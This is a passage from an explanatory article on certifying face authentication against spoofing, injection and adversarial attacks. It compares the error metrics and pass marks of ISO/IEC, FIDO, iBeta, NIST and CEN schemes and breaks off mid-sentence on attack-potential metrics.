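# Certifying the robustness of face authentication against spoofing and adversarial attacks

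## What is attacked in face authentication, and what does "certified" mean?

Face authentication uses a camera and a recognition model to decide whether the person asking for access is the user who enrolled. People use it to unlock phones, approve payments and prove their identity online to a bank or public office. The check is one-to-one, meaning the system compares the person's face with the data it holds for the user they claim to be. Someone can make that claim just by picking up the user's phone. The field's standard vocabulary, published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls this check "biometric verification" and discourages "authentication" as a synonym (ISO/IEC, 2022), but "authentication" remains the everyday term.

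In face authentication, "certified" has two meanings. Certification bodies use it for a product that passed the tests of a standard, and machine learning researchers use it for a mathematical guarantee about a model. The scope of either claim depends on where in the login process an attack can act.

### One login, step by step

Suppose Anna enrolled last year and now holds up her phone to log in to her bank. The camera captures an image of her face. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, checks whether a live person or an artefact such as a photograph is in front of the camera, sometimes using extra sensors. A neural network then turns the image into a list of numbers, a step called feature extraction. These numbers should differ little between two pictures of Anna and much more between Anna and anyone else. The system compares the new list with her template,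 the list it stored when she enrolled, and checks the resulting score against a threshold.

The arithmetic is short. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition models, write f(x) for the features of an image x and measure the distance between two images as

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The verifier declares a match when D falls below a threshold δ. Because the networks scale every feature list to length one, D always lies between 0 and 4. For ArcFace, a widely used model, the threshold that worked best on a standard set of photographs was 1.432.

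The bank still has a decision to make after a match, because it may have further rules about the payment or the device. A match also does not establish who is at the camera. ISO/IEC explains in a note to the vocabulary that confirming a claim "does not determine truth" but indicates that the score met a threshold.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Even without an attacker, the comparison goes wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that end in a non-match. Both rates depend on δ, as an invented example shows. Ten same-person comparisons have distances 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and ten different-person comparisons have distances 1.0, 1.25, 1.45, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

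| Threshold δ | Same person, wrongly rejected (FNMR) | Different person, wrongly matched (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1.2 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1.65 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two groups of distances overlap, so no threshold brings both errors to zero. Only a better model or better images can separate the groups.

Operators usually set the threshold on the strict side, because a user whom the system wrongly rejects can try again. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better in every demographic group and recommend an FNMR below 5%. They also cap consecutive failures: a system with PAD must disable biometric login after at most 100. If those were 100 independent draws at one in 10,000, a stranger would get in about 1% of the time.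 (Repeated tries by one stranger are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

The stranger in this calculation shows his own face and does not try to pass as Anna. NIST specifies the FMR for this "zero-effort" case. It allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator (something the user has), partly because the FMR does not account for active impersonation. The current ISO/IEC vocabulary similarly warns that comparisons between different people, which testers used to call "impostor trials", do not accurately model how a system behaves against real impostors. A system with an excellent FMR may therefore still accept any decent photograph of Anna. In fact, a good matcher *should* match a photograph of Anna to Anna, which is why PAD is needed to reject it.

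### Where attacks enter and what they change

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as any presentation to the capture subsystem with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. Examples include holding a print or a screen up to the camera, or wearing a mask. In these attacks the sensor works normally and accurately records what the attacker puts in front of it. The standard does not cover tampering with the sensor or with the connection behind it.

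In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the captured sample on its way to feature extraction, so the matcher receives a video the camera never recorded. According to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a draft and not an adopted standard, this requires partial control over the device, which in most cases means the device is unsupervised. The injected material may be a deepfake or an unaltered recording of the victim. A PAD system that looks for the texture of paper or the glow of a screen will find neither in a genuine recording, because the attacker did not use paper or a screen to show it to the camera. The draft therefore distinguishes defences that examine the content from defences that protect the route, such as virtual-camera detection and cryptographic protection of the channel, and recommends both.

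Presentation and injection attacks also differ in scale. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, a trade-press account of work at the European Association for Biometrics, describes presentation attacks as mostly manual and small, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the process many times.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed so that a model gives the wrong answer. An attacker can adjust the pixels of his own picture until the network's features for it land close to Anna's, while the picture may still look like him to a human. The term covers only the change to the image, so the attacker still needs a way to get the image to the model. Injection delivers the computed pixels exactly, whereas printing, lighting and the lens all alter them when the attacker presents the image to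 the camera.

Some wearable objects are both presentation attacks and adversarial attacks. Yang and colleagues mention spectacle frames whose printed pattern lets the wearer evade recognition or pass as someone else. The frames are a presentation attack under the ISO/IEC definition because the attacker shows them to a working camera to interfere with the system. Their pattern is also an adversarial perturbation because it was computed against a model. ISO/IEC defines liveness detection as determining whether the sample comes from a living person present at the point of capture, and treats it as a subset of presentation attack detection (PAD). The wearer has real skin and a pulse, and can turn his head when asked. A PAD subsystem that relied on liveness alone would therefore correctly classify him as live and let him through to a matcher that then fails. A broader PAD subsystem could look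 for the frames themselves, but it would have to distinguish them from the spectacles that honest users wear. How often such frames work in front of a real camera has to be measured separately.

### Impersonation, evasion and the threat model

The wearer of those frames might want the system to take him for a specific other person (impersonation) or to fail to recognise him (evasion, which Yang and colleagues call dodging). In their notation, impersonation tries to make images of two different people match, and evasion tries to stop two images of the same person from matching.

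Impersonation is the main worry for a login, since someone who evades recognition at his own bank only locks himself out. Evasion does matter in some cases. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the companion standard on testing, describes a person forced to unlock a device who would rather the system rejected him. Evasion also matters at enrolment, if the operator checks whether a new applicant is already on file under another name. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally the harder of the two attacks. A robustness figure that rests on evasion attacks, or pools both kinds, therefore does not directly measure how well a login resists impersonation.

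The attacker's goal is one part of a threat model, which describes the attacker an evaluation considers. The other parts are the attacker's knowledge and capability. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how changing each pixel affects its output. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Defenders should also assume that the attacker has a picture of the victim because, as NIST observes, faces are not secrets and anyone can take a picture. Capability covers what the attacker may do, from holding up a printed photo to controlling the phone. For adversarial perturbations, researchers usually express capability as a limit on the size of the change.

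### Measuring the size of a change

That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Comparing a perturbation with it requires a norm, a rule that turns the changes to all the pixel values into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of four grey pixels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, shows how they differ.

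| Image | Pixel values | ℓ∞ size of change | ℓ2 size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel brighter by 4 | 104, 154, 204, 54 | 4 | √(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8 |
| One pixel brighter by 8 | 100, 150, 208, 50 | 8 | √(8²) = 8 |

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 8 may make either change, but one with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 may make only the first. Budgets in different norms are not on a common scale, and the gap widens with image size. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, the crop size in *RobFR*, has 37,632 values, and raising each by 1 is a change of size 1 in ℓ∞ and about 194 in ℓ2.

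Yang and colleagues define the impersonator's task as follows. Given his own image x and an image xʳ of the victim, he looks for the x′ that minimizes the distance D(x′, xʳ) while staying within the budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. He succeeds if D(x′, xʳ) < δ.

The usual reason for a small ε is that people should not notice the change. This reason fits authentication less well than some other uses of image recognition, because nobody is watching an unattended login. An attacker who injects images has no reason to stop at ε. Without some limit, though, the question about the model would be meaningless, because he could substitute Anna's photograph and the matcher would be right to call it a match. The budget is better read as defining one specific weakness than as describing what criminals can do. A change can also far exceed the budget without looking suspicious. If spectacle frames cover 5% of the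 crop and change each value there by 100, the change measures 100 in ℓ∞ and more than 4,300 in ℓ2, far outside a budget of a few grey levels per pixel, even though a man wearing glasses looks ordinary.

### Two meanings of "certified"

A certificate of conformity is a certification body's statement that a product passed the tests of a standard or scheme. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login technology, runs one such scheme. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) include criteria for false rejections, for the acceptance of impostors' presentation attacks and, in remote identity verification by face, for injection attacks. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters a model's decision on a given input. For example, it might guarantee that a verifier that rejects a particular photograph of Ben as Anna would still reject it after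 any change of ℓ2 size up to 2. The certified radius for that photograph is then 2.

| | Certificate of conformity | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A certification body, on a laboratory's evidence | Whoever runs the proof method on the model, often a researcher or the developer |
| About what object | A product, in the version that the laboratory tested | One model's decision on one given input |
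| On what grounds | Results from a finite number of trials, judged against published criteria | A mathematical argument that covers every change in the stated set |
| What would refute it | Evidence that the tests departed from the standard, or that the product did not meet the criteria | One change inside the set that flips the decision, or an error in the proof |

Readers are most likely to misinterpret the last row. Suppose a thief defeats a certified phone with a new kind of mask. The certificate of conformity may still be true, because it reported only how the product performed against the artefacts in the test. ISO/IEC warns that error rates measured on one set of artefacts may not apply to another, and that another laboratory may not reproduce them. Even a failed repeat of the tests is therefore weaker evidence against the certificate than in most engineering fields. A single counterexample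 within the radius, however, disproves a robustness certificate. The thief's mask is not such a counterexample, because it changes the image by far more than any small radius allows.

The man in the printed spectacles may fall outside both the laboratory's finding and the mathematical guarantee. The finding covers him only if the testers tried frames of that kind, and the guarantee covers him only if its stated set of changes includes large ones confined to a patch of the face.

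## What do biometric standards and certification schemes test?

A test of face authentication needs a method and a pass mark, which usually come from different sources. The method comes mainly from ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023, the standard on testing presentation attack detection (PAD). It defines what a laboratory should count and report but does not set how many attacks may succeed. Certification schemes, government guidelines and commercial laboratories add their own limits, which differ considerably. Two products "tested to ISO 30107-3" may therefore have faced quite different attacks.

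### What the ISO/IEC standard measures

The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks that "take place at the biometric capture device during presentation". It also excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". A system can therefore get a perfect result under the standard and still accept injected video or store its templates without protection, because testers check neither.

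The basic unit of testing is the attack species, a class of artefacts made by the same method from different people's features. Fifteen prints on matt paper, each showing a different person, belong to one species. The tester can evaluate the presentation attack detection (PAD) subsystem alone, the data capture subsystem (which also has to acquire a usable sample), or the full system, including the matcher. Each level has its own metrics, so a report that leaves out the level is hard to interpret.

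Two error rates describe the presentation attack detection (PAD) subsystem. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack presentations using one species of attack instrument that the subsystem classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attack presentations using one species of instrument that the full system accepts.

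In a hypothetical test, a laboratory makes paper masks of enrolled users and presents them to the system 100 times. The same users log in normally 200 times. The system accepts an attempt only if it passes both presentation attack detection (PAD) and the face matcher.

| What happens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PAD wrongly passes 20 of the 100 mask presentations | 20 / 100 | APCER = 20% |
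| The matcher accepts 15 of those 20 | 15 / 100 | IAPAR = 15% |
| PAD wrongly flags 6 of the 200 honest logins | 6 / 200 | BPCER = 3% |
| The matcher fails to recognise the user in 4 more | (6 + 4) / 200 | False reject rate = 5% |
| IAPAR plus false reject rate | 15% + 5% | RIAPAR = 20% |

The false reject rate (FRR) in the fourth row is the share of honest transactions that the system rejects for any reason, so it is broader than the matcher's false non-match rate. The last row is the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), the sum of IAPAR and FRR, which ISO/IEC added in the 2023 edition. A vendor can always lower IAPAR by making the system stricter, but it will then reject more honest users. A system that rejects everybody has an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, so its RIAPAR is 100%. The sum doesn't show how much each rate contributes, though. A RIAPAR of 20% could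 also mean that the system accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 19% of users, which a bank would probably regard as a very different product.

The gap between APCER and IAPAR in the example comes from five masks that fooled the detector but did not look enough like the victim. IAPAR better indicates whether a thief gets in, but it can make PAD look more effective than it is, because poor masks also lower it. A vendor's "liveness" result and "full system" result are therefore not interchangeable, even when both are percentages from the same laboratory.

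### Why the worst species counts

Suppose a laboratory tests five species of attack instrument, and the system accepts none of the attacks from four species and 20% of those from the fifth. The average is 4%, but an attacker who knows or discovers which species works will use it and succeed one time in five. The average also depends on which species the laboratory tests. Adding five more that the system always rejects would lower it to 2% without any change to the product.

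ISO/IEC therefore have testers analyse each species separately. For a given attack potential (a graded score of the effort an attack needs), the standard summarises results by the success rate of the most successful species. ISO/IEC give an example with ten species. One system detects every presentation of nine species and none of the tenth, or 90% overall, while another detects 85% of each species. In a security analysis, the first system is worse despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can defeat it every time. The ranking reverses only if something prevents attackers from using that species, such as a guard who would notice it.

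The reported rate for the worst species covers only those tested, so a more effective species may exist. ISO/IEC also point out that any rate above zero for a species proves only that the artefact can succeed. Another tester, or the same one after practice, might do better with identical materials. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that varying the material, thickness, moisture and other properties could easily yield tens of thousands of species, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations.

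Little of this testing can be automated, because PAD systems often use extra sensors, and a database of recordings from one device may lack the signals that another needs. ISO/IEC add that slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. A certificate may therefore not apply to a system that has been updated since the test.

### FIDO's two programmes

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets pass marks for these metrics in two certification programmes. The component programme certifies the biometric part of a login device, such as the face recognition in a phone. The face verification programme certifies systems for remote identity verification, which compare a selfie with the portrait in an identity document. Accredited laboratories run the tests for both programmes, and FIDO issues the certificates of conformity.

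The presentation attack test is the same size everywhere. The laboratory enrols 15 people, selects 14 species of artefact, and makes one artefact of each species for each person, 210 in all. It presents each artefact in ten transactions, for 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. The vendor sets the decision threshold, which stays fixed for both the attack test and the false-match test.

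The component programme has four levels. The digit in each level's name indicates the limit on attacks, and a plus sign indicates a larger test of ordinary matching.

| Component level | People in the matching test | Laboratory limit on false accepts | Laboratory limit on false rejects | IAPAR limit per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% (22 of 150) |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% (22 of 150) |
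| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% (10 of 150) |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% (10 of 150) |

These values come from FIDO's table, but its text assigns the 1% false-accept limit to BioLevels 1 and 1+ and the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because 25 people with ten stored transactions each yield only 6,000 comparisons between different people, too few to demonstrate an error rate below 0.01%. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must support the 0.01% figure with its own data, and the laboratory checks the vendor's report.

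Face verification has two levels, with 25 and 100 people in the matching test. At both levels, the system may accept no more than 7% of the attack transactions from any one species and no more than 4% of all attack transactions together, which FIDO translates into 84 of 2,100. With only the pooled limit, a system could accept 84 of the 150 transactions from a single species, or 56%, and still pass, while with only the per-species limit it could accept ten from every species, or 140 in total. The five-species example above averages 4% but would fail because one species reached 20%.

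How hard are the attacks? FIDO sort them into three levels by time, expertise, equipment and access to the victim's features.

- Level A takes a layman at most a day. For faces it includes a printed photograph, a photograph on a screen, and a video that a cheap deepfake tool has animated from one photograph.
- Level B takes up to a week and some proficiency. It includes paper masks, and video of the victim on a screen.
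- Level C needs experts, special equipment or more than a week. It includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes.

The laboratory selects six attack species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C, so even BioLevel 2+ certification is not evidence that a system resists silicone masks. FIDO fairly describes its test as focusing on attacks that "require minimal expertise", but a buyer who sees the word "certified" could easily miss that limit.

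Fourteen species may also be less varied than they sound. FIDO counts each make and model of printer as a separate species, and does the same for phones, tablets and monitors that display a photograph, so six Level A species could be several printers and several screens. Testing different devices is useful because a detector may rely on the reflection of ink or the glow of a display, but it covers a narrow range of attacks thoroughly and provides little evidence about others. FIDO's secretariat does review the selection of species, partly to keep laboratories comparable.

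The laboratory must check the quality of each artefact, for instance by showing that it can pass a different biometric system with no PAD. This check should exclude masks that resemble nobody, which would produce the misleadingly low IAPAR described above. The laboratory also gives the vendor the recipes and materials well in advance, so the vendor can tune its detector to them, and an unannounced attack might succeed more often. If the system fails to capture an artefact, the transaction stays in the total but does not count as an error, because the system may respond to an attack by not capturing it.

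The pass marks apply to one transaction, but a thief can usually attempt several. FIDO mention an authenticator that allows five biometric transactions before it asks for a PIN, and they cap face verification at five. If the transactions were independent, a species at the 7% limit would succeed at least once in five with probability 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, and one at the 15% limit with probability about 56%. In practice they are not independent, because a thief typically presents the same artefact to the same phone, and some artefacts may work nearly always and others never. The calculation still shows that the 7% limit is not the risk from a stolen phone.

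These limits are tighter than earlier ones. A 2018 draft required an attack success rate below 20% for most attack species and below 50% for all of them. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020, then split it into two levels, 15% and 7%, in 2021. It added deepfake videos shown on a screen to the attack list in 2023, and the face verification programme followed in 2024. FIDO expects to revise the levels again as knowledge of particular attacks spreads, so the edition of the requirements matters when comparing two certificates.

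### Laboratory levels and platform classes

Many vendors advertise "ISO Level 2", but the levels are defined by testing laboratories, not by ISO. The best-known source of them is iBeta, a commercial test laboratory in the United States. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes two versions of its Level 2 test. Both take six to eight weeks and require a pass at Level 1 first. The liveness-only version uses 10 people and 750 presentations, and the full-system version uses six people and 300 presentations. Each version uses five species of spoof, typically masks of silicone, latex or resin and the output of 3D animation software. The material for each species may cost up to $300. To pass, a system may let through at most 1% of the spoof presentations.

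iBeta's Level 2 test is smaller than FIDO's, but it uses harder attacks and sets a stricter limit. It includes silicone masks, which FIDO classes as Level C attacks and no FIDO certification level covers. However, the cap on material cost is only a rough measure of effort, because it does not limit the skill of the mask-maker, which may matter more than the silicone. The result also depends on how the laboratory applies the 1% limit. If it pools all 750 presentations, with 150 per species, seven successful attacks would stay within the limit even if they all came from one species, where the success rate would be nearly 5%.

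Other laboratories number their levels differently. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD IAD tests by BixeLab Ingenium* lists Levels 1 to 3 for presentation attacks and Level 5 for injection attacks. "Level 2" is therefore almost meaningless without the scheme's name and edition, since it may refer to a FIDO limit of 7%, an iBeta test with masks, or the second level of another laboratory's scheme.

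Google, which develops Android, also sorts the biometrics on Android phones into three classes, based partly on how often spoofs get past them, and apps can require the strongest class. These classes are part of Android's own compatibility rules and are not FIDO levels or ISO/IEC ratings, although all three address much the same question about spoofs.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4*, which covers mobile devices, adapts the general method to phones that operate as closed systems and gives some numerical values as best practice. It narrows the tester's choices, and FIDO draw on it for their procedures but set the pass marks themselves.

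### NIST's requirement for identity proofing

NIST sets login requirements at three levels of assurance in SP 800-63B-4, but its clearest limit on presentation attacks is in a separate volume, SP 800-63A-4. That volume covers identity proofing, which means establishing who someone is when they open an account. It requires providers that collect and compare biometrics remotely to use PAD with an IAPAR below 7%. All PAD tests must conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023. Independent bodies must also test the providers' recognition and attack detection algorithms periodically, and providers must publish at least a summary of the results.

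The limit became stricter during drafting, down from 0.15 in the second public draft. The vendor FaceTec quoted that figure in its comments and complained that the draft did not require compliance with a standard such as ISO/IEC 30107-3, which the final text names. According to a comment published by NIST (2020), a passage on biometric logins in the previous edition only *recommended* PAD and recommended that tests show at least 90% resistance for each relevant species, which would correspond to an attack success rate of at most 10%.

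NIST's 7% limit matches FIDO's, but NIST specifies no species, number of people or level of attack. The reference to ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not supply these details. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical community that works on security evaluations of biometrics, commented on an earlier draft that the relevant clause of the 2017 edition mainly defines metrics and gives little information about how to perform the test. Two laboratories could therefore both report an IAPAR below 7% in good faith, even if one used photographs and the other silicone masks. A provider who wants the stronger evidence has to ask which species the laboratory used.

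### How injection attacks are tested

The PAD limits described so far do not cover video that an attacker injects behind the camera. FIDO's face verification programme requires the vendor to document its protections against injection and replay, and the laboratory verifies that the documentation meets the requirement. The laboratory does not have to attempt an injection, although FIDO says future drafts may include penetration testing. The component programme has no such requirement. FIDO mentions defences that ask for something hard to prepare in advance, such as random colours of light on the face or an unannounced phrase, but the laboratory assesses these through documentation too.

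NIST go further for remote identity proofing. Providers must use technical controls that raise confidence in a genuine sensor, for instance by detecting a virtual camera, an emulator or a jailbroken phone. They must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery and test any automated analysis on genuine media and on "available attack artifacts". They also have to document which kinds of artefact they used and how often the algorithm missed them. NIST set no maximum for that miss rate, so a provider could comply with a weak detector as long as it kept honest records. (Organisations that rely on the provider can request the figures.)

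Europe has a dedicated injection test, CEN/TS 18099:2024, a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) that laboratories use to evaluate products. Such a test must combine a route, called an *injection attack method*, with some content, called an *injection attack instrument*. The method might be a virtual camera or a device emulator, and the instrument might be a recording of the victim or a deepfake. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, a test laboratory places the possible routes before, within and after the app. A defence that blocks one route may not block another.

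The evaluation also measures how often a system rejects honest users (BPCER), since a system could stop every injection by refusing all video. The vendor iProov (2026) says CEN/TS 18099 allows a BPCER of up to 15% and reports 1.3% for its own product. The limit is lenient, since it lets a system reject slightly more than one honest user in seven. iProov's account of its own success is weak evidence of how demanding the attack tests were.

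The specification has a "substantial" and a "high" certification level. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports a substantial-level result for the French company Unissey, which planned to reach the high level in 2026. Identomat obtained a high-level result for its iOS framework, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Because an attacker's routes into an app depend on the operating system, a bank can infer little from an iOS result about the same vendor's product on Android, where most injection attacks happen, according to Ingenium.

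An acceptance rate is also harder to interpret for injection attacks than for masks. A person holding up a mask gets only a few tries, each of which takes effort, but an attacker who has found a working injection route can use it many times. An acceptance rate of 7% would offer little protection unless something else limited the number of tries. The evaluator may therefore learn more from finding one route that works than from measuring how often it works.

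The draft international standard ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers definitions, detection systems, mitigation and how to create a test plan. The project was initially planned to take about three years, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The ballot text dates from 2024, which suggests completion around 2027. In July 2026, Biometric Update still described ISO/IEC 25456 as in development and CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification of its kind in operation. The experts it cites expect the international standard to weight attacks by complexity, and they are discussing a minimum list of attack methods that every evaluation would include.

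Biometric Update reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, already requires testing and documented evidence of injection attack detection, ahead of the ISO/IEC text.

| Scheme or document | Size of the attack test | Face attacks it specifies | Limit | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO component programme | 15 people, 14 species, 2,100 transactions | Prints, screens, paper masks, deepfakes on a screen | IAPAR of 15% or 7% per species, by level | Outside the programme |
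| FIDO face verification | 15 people, 14 species, 2,100 transactions | The same | IAPAR of 7% per species and 4% overall | Check of the vendor's documentation |
| iBeta Level 2, liveness only (2022) | 10 people, 5 species, 750 presentations | Typically silicone, latex or resin masks and 3D animation | 1% | Outside PAD testing |
| iBeta Level 2, full system (2022) | 6 people, 5 species, 300 presentations | The same | 1% | Outside PAD testing |
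| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | IAPAR below 7% | Mandatory controls and media analysis, no maximum miss rate |
| CEN/TS 18099:2024 | Depends on the evaluation | None at the camera | BPCER of at most 15%, according to iProov | The subject of the test, at substantial and high levels |

### Do any of these tests require adversarial inputs?

The FIDO, iBeta and NIST requirements do not oblige testers to compute an attack against the recognition model or to know its architecture or parameters. FIDO, whose text is the most explicit, assumes for its attack levels that the attacker's knowledge of the product is "public" and that access is easy, because anyone can buy a sample and practise on it. Its examples of face attacks are photographs, videos, deepfakes and masks, all of which imitate the victim. They do not include patterns designed only to shift the matcher's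 features.

One FIDO rule comes closer than the rest to testing adversarial attacks. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the underlying technology, which FIDO says would require access to the product. For a phone with a near-infrared camera, this might mean artefacts that look right in infrared light. The tester adapts the attack to the sensor and can learn from how the product responds, so the test goes beyond a fixed list of photographs and the attacker has some knowledge of the target. But a product that resists these four artefacts can still be vulnerable to an image that an algorithm has designed to fool its neural network.

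The ISO/IEC standards give laboratories more room to test adversarial attacks. They define a species of attack instrument by a common production method and different biometric characteristics, and printed spectacle frames computed for several victims would meet that definition. ISO/IEC 30107-3 also has a clause on iterative testing to identify effective artefacts, which resembles optimisation done by hand. A laboratory may therefore test such frames under the standard, and the resulting IAPAR would be as valid as any other, but a claim of conformity does not imply that it did so. FIDO's reporting rules, which draw on the ISO/IEC series, require the report to include what the evaluator knew about the PAD mechanisms. A reader with the full report could use this to judge how informed the attack was, but the laboratory may give that report only to the vendor and FIDO.

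Adversarial perturbations would fit more naturally in injection testing, since the computed pixels reach the model intact. NIST's phrase "available attack artifacts" includes forged and manipulated images, so a provider could add perturbed ones, but existing deepfakes would satisfy the wording. For CEN/TS 18099, Biometric Update mentions replays, device emulators and manipulation of programming interfaces as forms of injection. Any of these could deliver an adversarial image, but a buyer would have to ask which instruments the evaluators injected to find out whether they tried one. Among the international texts, ISO/IEC 19989, a series on the security evaluation of biometrics, comes closest to including such attacks. In a passage that FIDO quotes, it covers attacks on captured data only where they exploit the behaviour of the recognition itself, with "algorithm weaknesses" as an example.

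FIDO's way of grading attacks by effort partly explains the omission. An attack belongs to Level C if even one factor (expertise, equipment, time or access to the victim's features) reaches that level. Frames that need an expert to compute them would therefore be Level C, like silicone masks, and fall outside the mandatory test, even if they were made of printed card and cost almost nothing to copy.

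## How do standards grade attack strength, and what does a clean test prove?

The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, grade attacks by points. Evaluators score each attack on several factors, and the total is its attack potential. Unlike FIDO's levels, this system can distinguish printed spectacle frames from silicone masks.

The assurance level of a Common Criteria evaluation determines how much attack potential the product should resist. According to ISO/IEC 30107-3, evaluators look for attacks only up to that level. A product can therefore pass at a low level even if the evaluators suspect that an attack requiring more effort would work.

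### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method scores five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it (the "window of opportunity") and equipment. According to the presentation slides *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, time scores 0 for up to a day and 19 for more than six months, and expertise scores 0 for a layman, 3 for someone proficient and 6 for an expert. The slides raise the questions of what makes someone "proficient" or "expert" and which equipment counts as "standard". Two careful evaluators could answer these differently and reach different totals.

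A single total also works poorly for an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat. In *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a report from the EU research project BEAT, Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) proposed splitting the attack into two phases, as evaluators of smart cards already did. *Identification* covers the effort of devising the attack and showing that it works, and may end with a step-by-step script. *Exploitation* covers the effort of carrying out the attack on a real target, possibly by a different person who only has to follow the script.

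Part 3 of *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989-3, 2020) covers presentation attacks under the Common Criteria, including functional tests, penetration tests with variations of an artefact, and the rating of any vulnerabilities these tests reveal. CEN's *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft that follows ISO/IEC 19989-3, includes a full set of points for both phases. It adds two factors to the original five: access to the victim's biometric characteristic and the degree of scrutiny. The editors had yet to add an eighth factor, replicability, and were considering negative points for it.

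### Scoring a printed photograph and a silicone mask

The points in the next table come from CEN's draft, but the level chosen for each factor is invented for this example. The target is an unattended login on a phone that anyone can buy. Each cell gives the points for identification plus those for exploitation.

| Factor | Printed photo from social media | Custom silicone mask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day, then under an hour: 1 + 0 | Under 25 working days, then under 7 per victim: 6 + 6 |
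| Expertise | Layman: 0 + 0 | Expert, then skilled: 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 + 0 | Public: 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 + 0 | Specialized: 2 + 4 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 0 + 0 | Easy: 0 + 0 |
| Access to the victim's face | Easy: 0 + 0 | Moderate: 4 + 4 |
| Scrutiny | None: 0 + 0 | None: 0 + 0 |
| Total | 1 | 33 |

CEN converts the total into a resistance grade and a vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN 1 to 5 in the Common Criteria).

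| Resistance | Total for the easiest attack that works | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | Below 10 | None |
| Basic | 10 to 19 | AVA_VAN.1 |
| Enhanced basic | 20 to 29 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Moderate or substantial | 30 to 39 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| High | 40 or more | AVA_VAN.4 or 5 |

A phone that accepts the printed photograph gets no rating. If the silicone mask is the easiest attack that works, the phone can still reach AVA_VAN.3. This is reasonable as long as the grade means that the phone resists attackers who cannot carry out a mask attack, but a buyer might take "substantial" to mean that the phone resists masks too.

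The mask's score of 33 is also uncertain. In a comment on the draft, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) noted that an attacker need not own expensive equipment, because public services may produce sophisticated masks. If a layman can order the mask, the points for expertise and equipment disappear and the total falls to 20. If photographs from the web are good enough to model the face, it falls to 12, and the mask's rating has dropped from moderate to basic. Tekampe and colleagues expect such differences and say that the smallest value should count, since an attacker will choose the easiest method. An evaluator who overlooks the option of ordering a mask would therefore give the phone too high a grade.

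The printed frames would also get a low score. Suppose they work on this phone, an expert can develop the method in under 25 days, and a layman can then make a pair for a new victim in under a day. The frames would score 6 + 5 for identification and 3 for exploitation, or 14 in total. If the expert also needed the product's most closely guarded details, such as the model's parameters, the total would rise by 6 points to 20. On CEN's scale, the frames could therefore be a much easier attack than the mask, and an evaluator working at AVA_VAN.2 or higher would then have reason to try them.

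### Error rates at a given attack potential

ISO/IEC 30107-3 combines these grades with error rates. Among its optional measures is the IAPAR (the share of impostor attacks that the full system accepts) at a given attack potential, written IAPAR_AP. It is the rate for the most successful species at that attack potential. For the detector alone, ISO/IEC define the equivalent measure as

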